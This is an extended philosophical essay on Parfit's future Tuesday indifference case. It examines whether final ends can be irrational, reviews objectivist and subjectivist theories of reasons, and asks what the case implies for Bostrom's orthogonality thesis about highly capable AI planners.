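# Must a highly capable planner respond to reasons about its final ends? Instrumental rationality, Parfit's future Tuesday case and advanced AI

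## The question, its terms and the man who ignores future Tuesdays

The British philosopher Derek Parfit (1942–2017) described future Tuesday indifference in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined a man who cares about his pains and pleasures in the normal way, except that he does not care at all about those that will fall on a future Tuesday. Philosophers use the case to ask whether someone who has his facts right and plans well can still be irrational because of what he wants. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Nick Bostrom applied the case to artificial intelligence, where it bears on whether a machine could be extremely good at planning and yet pursue something that looks senseless.

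Suppose it is Monday, and the man needs an operation this week. The hospital can do it on Tuesday, when it will cause him pain of 10, or on Wednesday, when it will cause him pain of 1. He books Tuesday. He knows that the pain would be ordinary pain on either day, that it would be far worse on Tuesday, and that he would be the one to feel it. He does not think that Tuesday is a holy day or that suffering will improve him. He knows that the name of the day is only a convention. Parfit stipulates that no other belief lies behind the choice, and that the man is simply indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays.

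He also makes no mistake in his planning. We can model his preferences by giving pain on a coming Tuesday a weight of 0 and pain on any other day a weight of 1. The weighted pain is then 0 × 10 = 0 for the Tuesday operation and 1 × 1 = 1 for the Wednesday operation, so he correctly picks the lower figure and books Tuesday. He would make the same booking if the Tuesday pain were 1,000.

This attitude is imaginary, and Parfit did not suppose otherwise. Parfit (1995) compared it with a real one, the bias towards the near, which leads people to put off an ordeal even when they know the delay will make it worse.

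### Ends, reasons and rationality

A final end is something an agent wants for its own sake. The man wants the booking because he wants the operation, and he presumably wants the operation because he wants to be well. He wants good experiences for their own sake, on every day except future Tuesdays. That exception is odd, and it is part of his final ends, not part of a plan for achieving them.

Instrumental rationality is skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to whatever ends the agent has. Bostrom calls roughly this skill "intelligence". The Tuesday man can have any amount of it. Someone with the same aims who misread the calendar and booked Wednesday instead would be a worse planner but would suffer less.

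A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of wanting, believing or doing something, whether or not it moves the agent. A motivating reason is the consideration on which the agent actually acts. In *Rationality and Reasons*, Parfit illustrates the difference with a hotel beside a canal. A guest who falsely believes that the hotel is on fire jumps into the water. His belief gives him a motivating reason, but he has no normative reason to jump, since there is no fire. If the canal is frozen and he has not noticed, he has a normative reason to stay where he is, but it cannot move him because he does not know about it. Parfit doubts that anyone can define a reason in other terms, because "counts in favour of" only means "is a reason for", so the concept has to be explained largely through examples.

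Unlike the hotel guest, the Tuesday man knows all the relevant facts. If the extra pain is a normative reason to book Wednesday, he knows about that pain and is not moved by it. On Parfit's account, what someone has reason to do depends on the facts, while what it is rational for him to do depends on his beliefs, so the guest who jumps may be acting rationally even though he has no reason to jump. When an agent knows the relevant facts, the two questions have the same answer. The case is useful partly because we can ask whether the Tuesday man is irrational without having to allow for a mistaken belief.

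Some philosophers accept motivational internalism, the view that sincerely judging that one ought to do something necessarily brings some motivation to do it. Even if they are right, that alone does not imply that the man would book Wednesday, because Parfit does not describe him as judging that he ought to.

Philosophers disagree about where normative reasons come from. Parfit held objectivism about reasons, the view that reasons to want things come from features of those things and not from the agent's desires. On this view, how the pain will feel gives the man a reason to want to avoid it, whatever he cares about on Monday. Subjectivism about reasons is the view that an agent's reasons ultimately depend on what it wants or cares about. If only the man's present concerns count, a subjectivist will struggle to show that he has any reason on Monday to choose the milder operation.

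A coherence requirement restricts how an agent's attitudes fit together without requiring any particular attitude. A familiar example forbids preferring X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. The Tuesday man meets this requirement because, at any given moment, he can rank all his prospects by how much pain they contain on days other than future Tuesdays, and a ranking by a single number cannot be circular. He does worse by a more demanding standard, which Richard Yetter Chappell describes in *Parfit's Ethics* as rational pressure to treat like cases alike. If pain feels the same on Tuesdays, someone who minds it on other days ought to mind it then too. But the man could meet this standard either by starting to care about Tuesday pain or by ceasing to care about pain on any day. Coherence alone does not favour either change, though Chappell thinks that giving up all concern about future agony would only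 compound the error.

A related idea is that of an arbitrary end, which treats two things differently although the agent can point to no difference between them that matters. Chappell made this criticism of the Tuesday man in a blog post, *Examples of Irrational Desires* (2007). In the comments, one reader imagines a person who wants all the week's troubles to fall on Tuesday so that he can get them over with. His choice of day may be arbitrary, but it is a choice of means, and Chappell does not object to it. The criticism does not apply to tastes either. Someone who likes chocolate more than vanilla has a good reason to prefer the chocolate ice cream, namely how the two will taste to them.

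Another reader goes further, arguing that if it is arbitrary to leave out Tuesdays, it may be just as arbitrary to leave out other people, then other organisms, and so on, until the only agent free of arbitrariness is one that has no preferences at all. Chappell replies that everything depends on which distinctions have genuine normative significance, and that the distinction between happiness and misery surely has it if any does. That is a fair reply for an objectivist, but it shows that "arbitrary" is not a neutral word. In the definition, "matters" can mean "matters to the agent" or "matters whatever the agent thinks", and the whole dispute about the Tuesday man depends on the difference between these two meanings.

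Finally, normatively thick rationality includes requirements on what an agent should want, as well as on how it pursues what it wants. The phrase adapts Bostrom's remark that some philosophers use "rationality" to mean something "normatively thicker" than what he means by "intelligence". Bostrom allows that the Tuesday man might fail to respond to what Parfit would call objective reasons, and so not be fully rational, even though his instrumental rationality is impeccable. Two people can agree about everything the man believes and does but disagree about whether he is rational, because only one of them is using the thick notion.

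### Two versions of the case

Parfit's own description is the future-only version, in which the man ignores coming Tuesdays but cares normally about pain while a Tuesday lasts. At midnight on Monday he starts to care about that Tuesday's pain, and the agony he arranged for himself is a few hours away.

The philosopher Sharon Street, who defended the attitude in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), pointed out how strange it makes the man's life. Chappell sets out her argument in a reply, *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). On Monday the man has to plan against his Tuesday self, who will try to cancel the operation, so a competent planner would look for a way to make the booking irrevocable. It is almost as if a new agent took over his body for a day, and one may wonder whether the trouble with the Monday man is that he is irrational or that he is wronging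 somebody.

In the constant version, the agent gives Tuesday pain no weight at any time, including on Tuesdays, so the regret disappears. Street argues that this man, once imagined in detail, is not so obviously irrational, because a person who feels pain and stays calm about it may not be suffering in the ordinary way. Street compares him to a Buddhist monk who distances himself from the pain of hot coals. Chappell objects that the example has now changed. If pain is easier to bear on Tuesdays, the man may be avoiding suffering much as anyone else would, and Tuesday just happens to be a good day for him to have operations. Even in a dungeon without a calendar, he could work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that he had stopped minding his pain.

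Chappell repairs the example by imagining a man whose psychology is the same all week and whose preference is about Tuesday as such. If he mistakenly thinks it is Wednesday, Tuesday's pain feels as agonizing to him as any other. He must choose between two sessions on a machine that produces experiences. The Tuesday session consists of intense suffering, and the operators trick him into believing it is Wednesday so that he cannot detach himself from it. The Wednesday session consists of moderate suffering. A man who gives no weight to Tuesday pain will take the Tuesday session. If he takes the Wednesday one, he cared about suffering all along and merely had an unusual way of escaping it. This constant version needs the man who takes the Tuesday session, since only he discounts the pain itself because of its date. Chappell finds his attitude as irrational as Parfit found the original man's.

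Which arguments apply depends on the version of the case. Arguments from regret, or from what a person loses by scheming against himself, count against the future-only man but not against someone whose attitude never changes. The objection that the man treats similar pains differently applies in both versions.

### Four readings of "must"

Must a highly capable planner respond to reasons about its final ends? The question has no single answer until one says what "must" means, and there are at least four candidates:

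- The planner is open to rational criticism if it does not respond.
- A planner that does not respond would not count as intelligent.
- A planner that does not respond could not stay capable.
- A very capable planner would in practice be unlikely to turn out that way.

Even if Parfit is right that the man's preference deserves criticism, the man is no worse at reading timetables, predicting what surgeons will do or getting his Tuesday appointments. Bostrom makes the same point about machines. He says it can be important to ask whether a system's conduct is prudent or morally justifiable, but this should not lead anyone to overlook the possibility of a system that fails such tests and is still very powerful.

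One may sensibly define intelligence to include seeing what is worth wanting, and on that definition the man might not count as intelligent. The definition doesn't change what he can foresee or arrange, and anyone who worries about a powerful machine would then need another word for that ability. To reach a conclusion about ability, one would have to show separately that a mind cannot plan well without judging ends well, which is a claim about how minds work.

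The claim that such a planner could not stay capable is of that kind. Even if it were true of some end, it would not follow that the end was irrational. Bostrom mentions an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might not remain intelligent for long. That end conflicts with the mind's abilities, but ends that nobody would criticise can also reduce ability. A violinist who gives up practising to nurse her father will lose some of her skill, and few people would call her end senseless. Conversely, an end might be quite senseless and do its owner no harm except pain on Tuesdays.

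The absence of Tuesday-indifferent people may reflect how humans acquire their concerns, and Bostrom stresses that human minds form a small, tight cluster among all possible minds. Their absence is therefore weak evidence that a capable agent could not have the attitude. But Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, concerns logical possibility. He notes that it does not imply that anyone could easily give a superintelligent agent a goal of their choosing. Similarly, an engineer would learn very little from a proof that a Tuesday-indifferent machine is possible about the odds of building one by accident.

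One inference between the readings is valid. If no planner with a certain kind of end could stay capable, we should expect few capable planners to have that end. But this inference only goes from inability to rarity, so it doesn't help someone who starts from the claim that the end is irrational.

### The main views

The four main views of the Tuesday man differ on whether his preference is irrational and on whether a very capable agent could have it. Views that agree on one question often disagree on the other. Parfit and those who define intelligence to include judging ends both condemn the preference, but the man in Parfit's example makes no mistake of fact or planning. Subjectivists also differ in how permissive they are. Chappell notes that a sophisticated subjectivist can require desires to cohere and avoid arbitrary distinctions, while still insisting that any desire could be rational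 when combined with the right other desires.

| View | Is the preference irrational? | Could a very capable agent have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Parfit | Yes. That the agony will fall on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it. | His argument does not rule it out, if "capable" means good at planning. |
| Subjectivists about reasons | Not in itself. Some allow that it clashes with the man's concern about other days. | Yes. Ability concerns the choice of means. |
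| Bostrom | He takes no stand. | Yes, in principle. |
| Those who hold that intelligence includes judging ends | Yes. The man fails to see what is worth wanting. | No, either because of what "intelligent" means or because planning well and judging ends well go together. |

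## Parfit's view that some final ends are irrational whatever the agent wants

Parfit (1984) introduced the Tuesday man in *Reasons and Persons* while arguing against the self-interest theory, on which each person has most reason to do whatever would be best for himself over his whole life. He thought its main challenger was the present-aim theory, on which what someone has most reason to do depends on what he wants or values at the time of acting. The present-aim theory has three versions, and on only one of them can there be something wrong with what the Tuesday man wants.

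### Three versions of the present-aim theory

On the instrumental version, each of us has most reason to do whatever would best fulfil our present desires. "Desires" here include intentions and projects, but not desires for mere means. If someone wants to join a library only to meet a librarian, and a friend introduces them, he has no unfulfilled desire left. Stronger desires count for more, though several weaker ones together can outweigh the strongest. The theory can be subtle, but it concerns only the choice of means. It draws on the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume, who wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger.

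The deliberative version replaces what the person actually wants with what he would want, at the time of acting, after ideal deliberation. Ideal deliberation requires him to know the relevant facts, think clearly and be free from distorting influences. A fact is relevant if learning it would change his desires. On this version, a man who wants to eat some mushrooms because he doesn't know they are poisonous has no reason to eat them.

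On the critical version, some desires are irrational in themselves and provide no good reason for acting. A set of desires can be irrational even if no single desire in it is, as when someone's preferences are circular. It can also be irrational because it lacks a desire that any rational person must have. If a well-informed and clear-headed person's desires have none of these faults, he has most reason to do what would best fulfil them. Parfit uses "irrational" to mean only "open to rational criticism", which is a matter of degree. In its ordinary sense, he says, the word is like "wicked", which expresses an extreme moral criticism.

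On Monday, the Tuesday man has no desire to avoid Tuesday's pain, so the instrumental version implies that he has most reason to book Tuesday. The deliberative version implies the same, because the case as described already includes everything that deliberation could add.

A deliberative theorist could reply that nobody with such a preference can be thinking clearly. Parfit answers that if this is true by definition, it concedes the point, since the theorist must first decide which desires are irrational in order to know what counts as clear thinking. The theorist could instead be making a factual claim that people who know the facts and think clearly never have such desires. Parfit says it is "hard to predict" whether this is true. Even if it were, he thinks, a complete theory of rationality should count these desires as irrational rather than rely on nobody having them. Otherwise someone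 who owned a doomsday machine and still preferred the end of the world to a scratched finger after flawless deliberation would be rational to switch it on.

Hume's followers object, more basically, that reasoning deals with truth and falsity and a desire cannot be false, so the only irrational desires are those that rest on a mistaken belief. Parfit replies that there are reasons for acting as well as reasons for believing, and that a desire can be irrational simply because it provides no reason for acting. People's reason for acting is usually something about what they want, and seldom the mere fact that they want it. Someone helps a stranger because she needs help, or reads a book because it is witty. This suggests that it is irrational to want something that is in no respect worth wanting, and more irrational to want something that is worth avoiding.

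Parfit's test permits many strange desires. The American philosopher Thomas Nagel imagined someone who would like there to be parsley on the moon, and Parfit calls this an excellent whim. He is nearly as tolerant of couples who are said to leap off precipices at the height of their ecstasy so that their lives end at the best point. He holds that likes and dislikes of sensations cannot be criticized at all. Some people love cold showers and others hate them, and many cannot bear the squeak of chalk but don't mind very similar squeaks. Preferences among possible pains and pleasures can be criticized, though someone may sensibly choose the worse pain as a penance or to toughen himself. The Tuesday man prefers the agony only because it will come on a Tuesday, which is no reason, and Parfit concludes that it is irrational to prefer the worse of two pains for no reason.

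However, a critical theorist needs both halves of the theory to conclude that the man should book Wednesday. If we strike out his preference for agony on Tuesday as irrational, he still has an ordinary wish to avoid pain on Wednesday and no wish to avoid it on Tuesday, so his remaining desires favour the Tuesday booking as much as before. The theorist has to add that any rational person must care about Tuesday's pain. The critical version allows for such required desires, but Parfit's outline does not settle what they are. It leaves open, for example, whether every rational person must care about morality and the needs of others.

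### Arbitrary lines

The man in the future Tuesday case is so bizarre that we may doubt whether we can learn anything from judging him. Parfit responds by comparing the bias towards the near, which is extremely common, with the attitude of an imaginary man who cares equally about everything in the next twelve months and half as much about everything after that. This man would choose three weeks of pain thirteen months from now over two weeks of pain eleven months from now, because he weighs the first at 3 × ½ = 1.5 and the second at 2 × 1 = 2. If asked why he prefers the longer ordeal, he can only say that it is more than a year away.

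Someone with the common bias cares less about a pain the further in the future it is, so his concern varies with the feature he would mention if asked to explain it. If his concern fell by 2 per cent a month, a week of pain would concern him roughly 4 per cent less at thirteen months than at eleven, and he would choose the shorter ordeal. Parfit says it is "perhaps defensible" to care less about a pain now because it is further off. He does not endorse the bias, which many writers think irrational, and he leaves the question to a later chapter. But he finds it hard to believe that a pain 53 weeks away could merit only half the concern of a pain 52 weeks away.

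Parfit makes the same comparison with distance in space. Many people care more about their neighbours or their own community than about strangers, and few would call them irrational. A man with what Parfit calls Within-a-Mile Altruism cares greatly about everyone living less than a mile from his home and little about anyone further away. He gives generously after a fire or flood within the mile, but gives nothing if it happens a mile and a quarter away. He really does care that much less about the people beyond the mile, and isn't just using it as a sensible limit on his charity. Parfit calls this irrational, because it is no reason to care less about a suffering stranger that he is just over a mile away rather than just under. He says that someone with no concern for others at all is deplorable but may not be irrational. The charge of irrationality is about where a person's concern stops,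 so it doesn't apply to someone who has none.

Parfit concludes that in all these cases concern drops because of a purely positional property that draws an arbitrary line, without any intrinsic difference in the thing the person cares about. But the arbitrary line can't fully explain why such an attitude is irrational. Imagine a man whose concern about a future pain shrinks gradually the closer the pain falls to noon on a Tuesday. His attitude has no sharp cutoff, but he would still arrange to be in agony at Tuesday lunchtime, and it is hard to see him as more reasonable than the original man. If both men are irrational while the bias towards the near is perhaps defensible, that must be because nearness to the present might be a reason to care more, while nearness to a Tuesday could not be a reason to care less. A theory that starts from present aims does little to explain this judgement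 about what counts as a reason.

### Reasons that come from what we want

Parfit's later theory starts from reasons instead. In *Rationality and Reasons* (2001), he divides theories into desire-based and value-based ones, which are close to subjectivism and objectivism about reasons. He holds that desires provide no reasons, which goes well beyond the critical present-aim theory.

Parfit knows that this sounds implausible, and he explains why so many people believe the opposite. What people want is usually worth achieving in some way, so both kinds of theory usually agree that they have some reason to pursue it. On the value-based account, the fact that makes an aim worth achieving gives someone a reason both to have the aim and to act on it, and they would have this reason even without the desire. When a desire does seem to make a difference, another fact explains it, such as that fulfilling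 the desire would be pleasant or that frustrating it would be distracting. For example, the claustrophobic person in *Reasons and Persons* knows that the small room is safe, so his urge to escape is irrational, but he intensely dislikes being there, which is a good reason to leave.

The two theories disagree most deeply about reasons for having desires. Parfit sorts these reasons in two ways. Object-given reasons come from facts about what we want, and state-given reasons from facts about our wanting it. Either kind can concern what is good in itself or what has good effects. If a friend is suffering, we may have all four reasons to want her suffering to end:

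| | Good in itself | Good for its effects |
|---|---|---|
| Object-given | The end of her suffering would be good in itself. | She could enjoy life again. |
| State-given | Our wanting it to end would be good in itself. | Our sympathy would comfort her. |

A subjectivist can find a substitute for three of these, since we may want her to enjoy life again, want to be people who feel sympathy, and want her to have the comfort of that sympathy. But he has no substitute for the first, a reason to want her suffering to end for its own sake. On his theory, that reason would have to come from a desire, and the only candidate is the desire that her suffering end. Having a desire cannot be our reason for having it. So Parfit argues that, on a desire-based theory, nothing about suffering itself gives anyone a reason to want it to stop.

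Parfit is inclined to accept what the philosopher T. M. Scanlon calls the buck-passing view. On this view, to call an ordeal bad is to say that it has features, such as being painful, that give reasons to avoid it, and its badness is not a further reason. Broome points out in *Giving reasons and given reasons* that Parfit also speaks of a fact as giving someone a reason, where most philosophers would say that the fact is the reason.

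The reason that the Tuesday man ignores on Monday is object-given. His indifference may still benefit him, perhaps by letting him sleep soundly on Monday nights while other patients lie awake. That would give him a state-given reason to be glad of his attitude, but the pain would be no less worth avoiding.

### The Agony Argument

In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit turned the point about suffering into an argument against subjectivism in general. It is one of three that he offers there, and the only one that he calls decisive, according to Sobel (2011), in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, who worked from a draft of the book. It concerns someone who does not care about a future agony and would not care about it even after informed deliberation:

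1. This person has a reason now to avoid the agony.
2. If subjectivism is true, he has no such reason, because avoiding the agony would serve no desire that he has now or would have now after informed deliberation.
3. So subjectivism is false.

The first premise depends on what agony is. As Sobel explains, Parfit thinks that the conscious state of having a sensation one dislikes is bad, not the sensation in itself, and that the dislike is not a response to any reason. This is his old point about cold showers. He adds that we can dislike only a sensation that we are having now, so nobody dislikes Tuesday's pain on Monday. On Monday, most people instead want not to be in a state that they will dislike, which Parfit calls a meta-hedonic desire. The future-only Tuesday man dislikes pain as much as anyone while it lasts, and lacks only this desire beforehand. Someone who did not mind the sensation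 when it came, like the monk with whom Street compares her Tuesday-indifferent man, would not be in agony, so the premise would not apply to him.

Parfit gives two arguments for the second premise. He argues that likes and dislikes are not desires, so a subjectivist cannot treat the dislike the man will feel on Tuesday as a desire that gives him a reason. He also argues that subjectivists can appeal only to desires the person has now or would have now if he deliberated with full information, so what the man wants on Tuesday cannot give him a reason on Monday. Sobel reports that Parfit stresses the second argument. That argument has to hold, because if the man's desperate wish on Tuesday to be out of pain already counted on Monday, a subjectivist could agree that he should book Wednesday.

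Very few people deny the Agony Argument's first premise, that everyone has a reason to avoid future agony. The argument counts against subjectivism only if its second premise is also true, that subjectivists cannot account for this reason. Sobel accepts the first premise and disputes only the second. If he is right, the argument fails, but the first premise is still enough to show that the Tuesday man has a reason to avoid the pain, and subjectivists can say so too.

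Parfit thinks we recognise the truth of that premise by intuition, and he does not derive it from anything more basic. In *Responses*, he compares such normative truths to those of logic and mathematics, which are not discoveries about the natural world and which no observation could confirm or refute. On his view, normative truths don't require any strange objects, just as mathematicians need not worry that arithmetic might be false because there are no numbers. The comparison clarifies his view but does not prove it to someone who lacks the intuition.

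### Reasons and behaviour

Parfit (1997), in *Reasons and motivation*, recommends regarding all reasons as external, meaning roughly that they do not depend on what would motivate the person. The Agony Argument relies on this, since it is about someone who has a reason even though no amount of informed reflection would move him. A reason can therefore apply to an agent that is unable to respond to it, so Parfit's view does not predict what anyone will do.

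An agent can also act against its reasons out of ignorance, like the hotel guest who had not noticed that the canal was frozen. Even an ideally rational planner could do this repeatedly if it had poor information. The Tuesday man is not ignorant in this way, so Parfit calls him irrational. This criticises his choice but does not imply that he will make a different one.

The part of Parfit's work that comes closest to a forecast is the Convergence Claim in *On What Matters*. Janaway (2016), in *Attitudes to suffering*, quotes the wording and describes it as an empirical prediction. Parfit says that people would have similar normative beliefs if all of them:

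- knew all the relevant non-normative facts,
- used the same normative concepts,
- understood the relevant arguments and reflected on them carefully, and
- were free from any distorting influence.

Elsewhere in the book, Parfit says "nearly all" of us would agree in our normative beliefs if we were well informed and unbiased. He needs this claim because he thinks we know normative truths by intuition. If well-informed and unbiased people still disagreed, it would be hard to believe that any of them could know these truths that way.

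The claim is only about beliefs, not desires, motives or acts. Even if everyone under these conditions would come to believe that there is most reason to avoid agony on Tuesdays, it would not follow that everyone would avoid it unless such beliefs also move people, which is a separate thesis held by motivational internalists. The conditions also exclude many possible minds. A planner that uses no normative concepts fails the second condition, however much it knows, so the claim has no implications for it. Counting indifference to Tuesdays as a "distorting influence" would make the claim easier to defend, but only by making it true by definition in the Tuesday man's case. Parfit had rejected that move in 1984, when deliberative theorists tried it with "thinking clearly".

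Parfit tests the claim on Friedrich Nietzsche, who seems to deny that suffering is bad. Parfit argues that Nietzsche does not really disagree with him, but Janaway argues that he does, because Nietzsche considers some suffering essential to a person's growth and thinks the value of suffering depends on the context. If Janaway is right, a thoughtful and influential philosopher rejects a belief that Parfit considered close to settled, which is some evidence against the prediction. But Nietzsche's view would not justify the Tuesday man's preference. On Janaway's reading, Nietzsche would agree that we have reason not to want suffering that remains brute and meaningless, and the man has no thought of gaining anything from his agony or finding meaning in it.

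Suppose a hospital uses a scheduling system that plans superbly but gives no weight to pain that patients will feel on a Tuesday. Its pattern of concern, if we can call it that, resembles Within-a-Mile Altruism, and Parfit's criticism applies to it directly. It is less clear that the system can recognise a reason. Parfit opens *Reasons and Persons* by remarking that, like his cat, he often simply does what he wants, and that he is then not using an ability that only persons have. This ability involves knowing that there are reasons and that some are better than others. A cat can stalk a bird very well without it, so we can't tell from the quality of the system's schedules whether the system has it.

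A machine that cared nothing for people would be far more frightening than one that ignored only what happened to them on Tuesdays. Yet it draws no arbitrary line by the standard Parfit used in 1984, when he was unwilling to say that a person with no concern for others must be irrational. He later held that suffering is bad impersonally as well as for the sufferer, which would give everyone a reason not to want it, though he accepted that not everyone yet agreed. Even if he is right, anyone who hopes that such a machine would come to care needs two further premises, which do not follow from the fact that agony is worth avoiding: that skill at planning brings with it the ability to recognise reasons, and that recognising a reason would change what the machine does.

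## The subjectivist view that no final end is irrational in itself

Subjectivists would not accept that agony is worth avoiding regardless of what an agent cares about. Many of them trace their view to David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the source of the remark about the scratched finger. Hume adds in the same passage that it is no more contrary to reason to prefer one's own acknowledged lesser good to one's greater good. This nearly describes the Tuesday man, who books the Tuesday operation even though he knows the Wednesday one would hurt far less.

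### Hume, Williams and the need for a motive

Hume thought that a desire, unlike a belief, does not represent anything, so it can be irrational only because of a belief it depends on. Donald Hubin (1991), in *Irrational Desires*, gives the example of a wish to wear a garlic necklace that depends on an irrational belief in vampires. Michael Smith, in *Parfit's Mistaken Metaethics*, reconstructs Hume's idea by dividing desires into parts. A desire for a means combines a desire for some end with a belief that the means will bring it about, and evidence can support that belief. A desire for something for its own sake contains no belief, so evidence cannot support it. The Tuesday man's beliefs about his operation are all true, so on Hume's view we have no grounds for criticising his preference.

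Hubin defends Hume's conclusion but thinks the argument for it fails, because an action can be irrational even when every belief behind it is sound. He imagines a gambler who knows that the events in a series are independent, cares only about winning, and still bets as though each event depended on the last. So rationality covers more than belief, as Parfit also said. But the gambler's mistake is about means. Hubin's "neo-Humean" can criticise this kind of mistake, and can also criticise a desire for its effects, such as a craving for late-night television that ruins the next day. But the neo-Humean holds that any basic desire for something attainable gives a person some reason to act on it.

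One objection to this view is that some desires make no sense. Elizabeth Anscombe's example was a person who wants a saucer of mud for no further purpose. Richard Norman argued that such a desire is unintelligible and therefore provides no reason for acting. Hubin replies that we may be unable to sympathise with this person, but that doesn't show that she has no reason to get her mud. If the complaint is that she can give no further reason for wanting it, the same is true of our own desire to avoid pain. We can explain that desire by human physiology but can't justify it by a deeper aim.

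Hubin answers Parfit's charge of arbitrariness in a similar way, arguing that whether something is arbitrary depends on the point of view. Whether a pain is mine or yours may not matter morally, but it matters a great deal to prudence. To show that the Tuesday man is irrational, Parfit would need to show that every rational agent must adopt some point of view from which it doesn't matter whether a pain falls on a Tuesday, and Hubin finds no such argument in *Reasons and Persons*. The man can't give a reason for his indifference, but the example requires that he have none. If he said that Tuesdays were special in some way, his indifference would depend on that belief and would not be basic.

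This is a good reply to anyone who claims to have proved that the man is irrational. It is less effective against Parfit, who relies on a judgement he expects readers to share. To reject that judgement, Hubin has to say that our aversion to agony has no more rational support than a taste for saucers of mud, and many people will find this harder to believe than Parfit's judgement about the Tuesday case. Hubin acknowledges that refuting his opponents' arguments does not establish his own view, which he recommends for its initial plausibility.

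Bernard Williams supported subjectivism with an argument about explanation. As Kogelmann summarises it in the student journal *The Dualist*, something can be a reason only if it could explain the agent's action, and Williams argued that reasons with no connection to the agent's motives cannot do this. He concluded that a person's reasons depend on what they could come to want by deliberating soundly from their existing motives, among which he counted loyalties and projects as well as desires. On Monday, the Tuesday man has no motive from which he could reason his way to caring about Tuesday's pain. Parfit, who thought all reasons were external, or independent of the agent's motives, rejected the requirement that reasons be connected to motives. Someone who accepts it can still say that the man would be moved by Tuesday's pain if he deliberated better, but must explain what his deliberation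 has left out.

Perhaps Parfit's man has failed to imagine the pain vividly enough. Sobel quotes Henry Sidgwick, who described such a pain as "foreseen but not fore felt", and expects that an accurate impression of the agony would cure most real people of their indifference. It might not cure everyone, as Sidgwick recognised, and Parfit's man is indifferent by stipulation. A desire also doesn't become irrational just because vivid imagination would destroy it, as Hubin argues against Richard Brandt, who had proposed roughly that test. A diner who wants tripe might lose his appetite if he repeatedly pictured where it comes from, but he still has a reason to order it while he wants it. To criticise the Tuesday man, we would need to show that his indifference *should* disappear when he imagines Tuesday, which is the point in dispute.

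### Street's coherent eccentrics

Sharon Street thinks it need not disappear. Her 2009 paper discusses "ideally coherent eccentrics", people who have their facts right and whose values don't conflict with one another, though nearly everyone finds those values bizarre. She argues that such people make no mistake. On her view, their reasons depend on their values just as ours depend on ours, and it is a contingent fact that future agony matters to us.

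She then has to explain why the Tuesday man seems irrational to almost everyone. Yonatan Shemmer (2020) describes her explanation in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*. Nearly all of us want to avoid future agony, either for its own sake or because of a more general desire, such as one for future pleasure. We find it hard to imagine anyone without such a desire, so we generalise too far from our own case. If we managed to imagine a consistent person who really did not care, our sense that he was irrational should fade.

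Street uses a calm, monk-like man, whom Chappell calls Indy, to produce this effect. Indy goes through regular psychological cycles, perhaps because of some strange evolutionary history, and his detachment from pain happens to fall on Tuesdays. He is equally unconcerned about Tuesday's pain whether he looks ahead to it or back on it. In *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, Chappell uses the choice between the two experience-machine sessions to present Street with a dilemma. If Indy takes the milder Wednesday session, he is reasonable, but he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he takes the Tuesday session, he is indifferent to it, but his detachment no longer explains why he seemed reasonable.

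The argument shows that we can't use Indy as evidence that genuine Tuesday indifference is reasonable, but not that the man who chooses the intense suffering is irrational. Chappell concludes that such indifference "seems (intuitively) as irrational as ever", which restores the intuition Street was trying to weaken. Street could accept that Indy was a poor example and still defend her general thesis, since a man who takes the Tuesday session knowing fully what it involves may be as coherent as anyone.

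But the experience-machine case gives some reason to doubt Street's explanation of the intuition. If the intuition came from our failure to imagine the man properly, it ought to weaken as the description becomes more precise. Chappell's description is more precise than Parfit's, and he finds the intuition as strong as before. One commenter on his post had doubted Parfit's claims while thinking of a detached agent, but agreed that the man in the new version seemed irrational. This is very little evidence, and Street could say that both of them were still reading their own horror of pain into the example. That may be true, but her explanation would be hard to test if no description of the man could stop people from doing this.

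### Sobel's Reason Transfer Principle

Shemmer introduces the dispute among subjectivists with a young mountaineer who jumps from rock to rock along the edge of a cliff. He knows that a fall could leave him disabled and that he would then curse his younger self, but he does not care about this now. Most subjectivists are what Shemmer calls currentists, who hold that only present desires are a basic source of reasons, so the mountaineer has no reason to be careful unless something he wants now provides one. Sobel disagrees. He tries to show that subjectivists can accept the first premise of the Agony Argument, that everyone has a reason now to avoid future agony. He relies on the Reason Transfer Principle: if someone will later have a reason to get something, he has a reason now to help himself get it.

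On Tuesday, Parfit's man will desperately want the pain to stop, which will give him a strong reason to escape it. By Sobel's principle, this gives him a reason on Monday to avoid the Tuesday operation. The principle does not determine how strong Monday's reason is. Suppose it is a fraction *w* as strong as Tuesday's, while the man's present concern about Wednesday's pain counts in full. The Tuesday operation then has a weighted pain of 10*w* and the Wednesday operation a weighted pain of 1, so he should book Wednesday if *w* is greater than one tenth.

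The principle also distinguishes well between the two versions of constant indifference. Indy will not mind his pain on Tuesday, so he will have no reason then to escape it, and therefore no reason that could transfer to Monday. The man on the experience machine will mind his pain very much, although only because the operators have deceived him about the day. Sobel thinks a subjectivist can treat a person's dislike of a sensation as a source of reasons, because nobody is better informed about a sensation than the person having it. If he is right, this man has a reason on Monday to choose the milder session, even though he gives Tuesday's suffering no weight.

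Sobel argues that subjectivists can apply the transfer principle even to someone who doesn't care about it, because they already accept requirements of this kind. They think that people have reason to take the means to their ends whether or not they feel like it, and that preferences should not be circular. They even take the claim that desires provide reasons to hold for people who have no desire for it to be true. Unlike a requirement to help people in distress, the transfer principle doesn't specify what anyone should care about. It only requires people to serve their own concerns, whatever they are. Sobel adds that if this makes him an objectivist by Parfit's definition, subjectivists should give up the label and keep the view.

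Shemmer objects that this defence is circular. Sobel says that following the principle serves one's concerns, but currentists deny that future concerns count now. Shemmer admits that it would be equally circular to reject the principle by assuming that only present concerns count, but he thinks Sobel still owes us a justification. Sobel also argues that because a person continues to exist over time, his future concerns are as much his own as his present ones. Shemmer answers that a person's birthday ten years from now is also his own, but he has no reason to celebrate it today.

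He also describes cases in which the principle seems to give the wrong result. Suppose I know that I will one day lose all my intellectual interests and devote my life to making money. I don't think such a life would be wrong, but I see nothing attractive in it. Sobel's principle implies that I should already be helping my future self get rich. This is much harder to believe than the claim that I should spare my future self from agony, although the principle applies equally to both.

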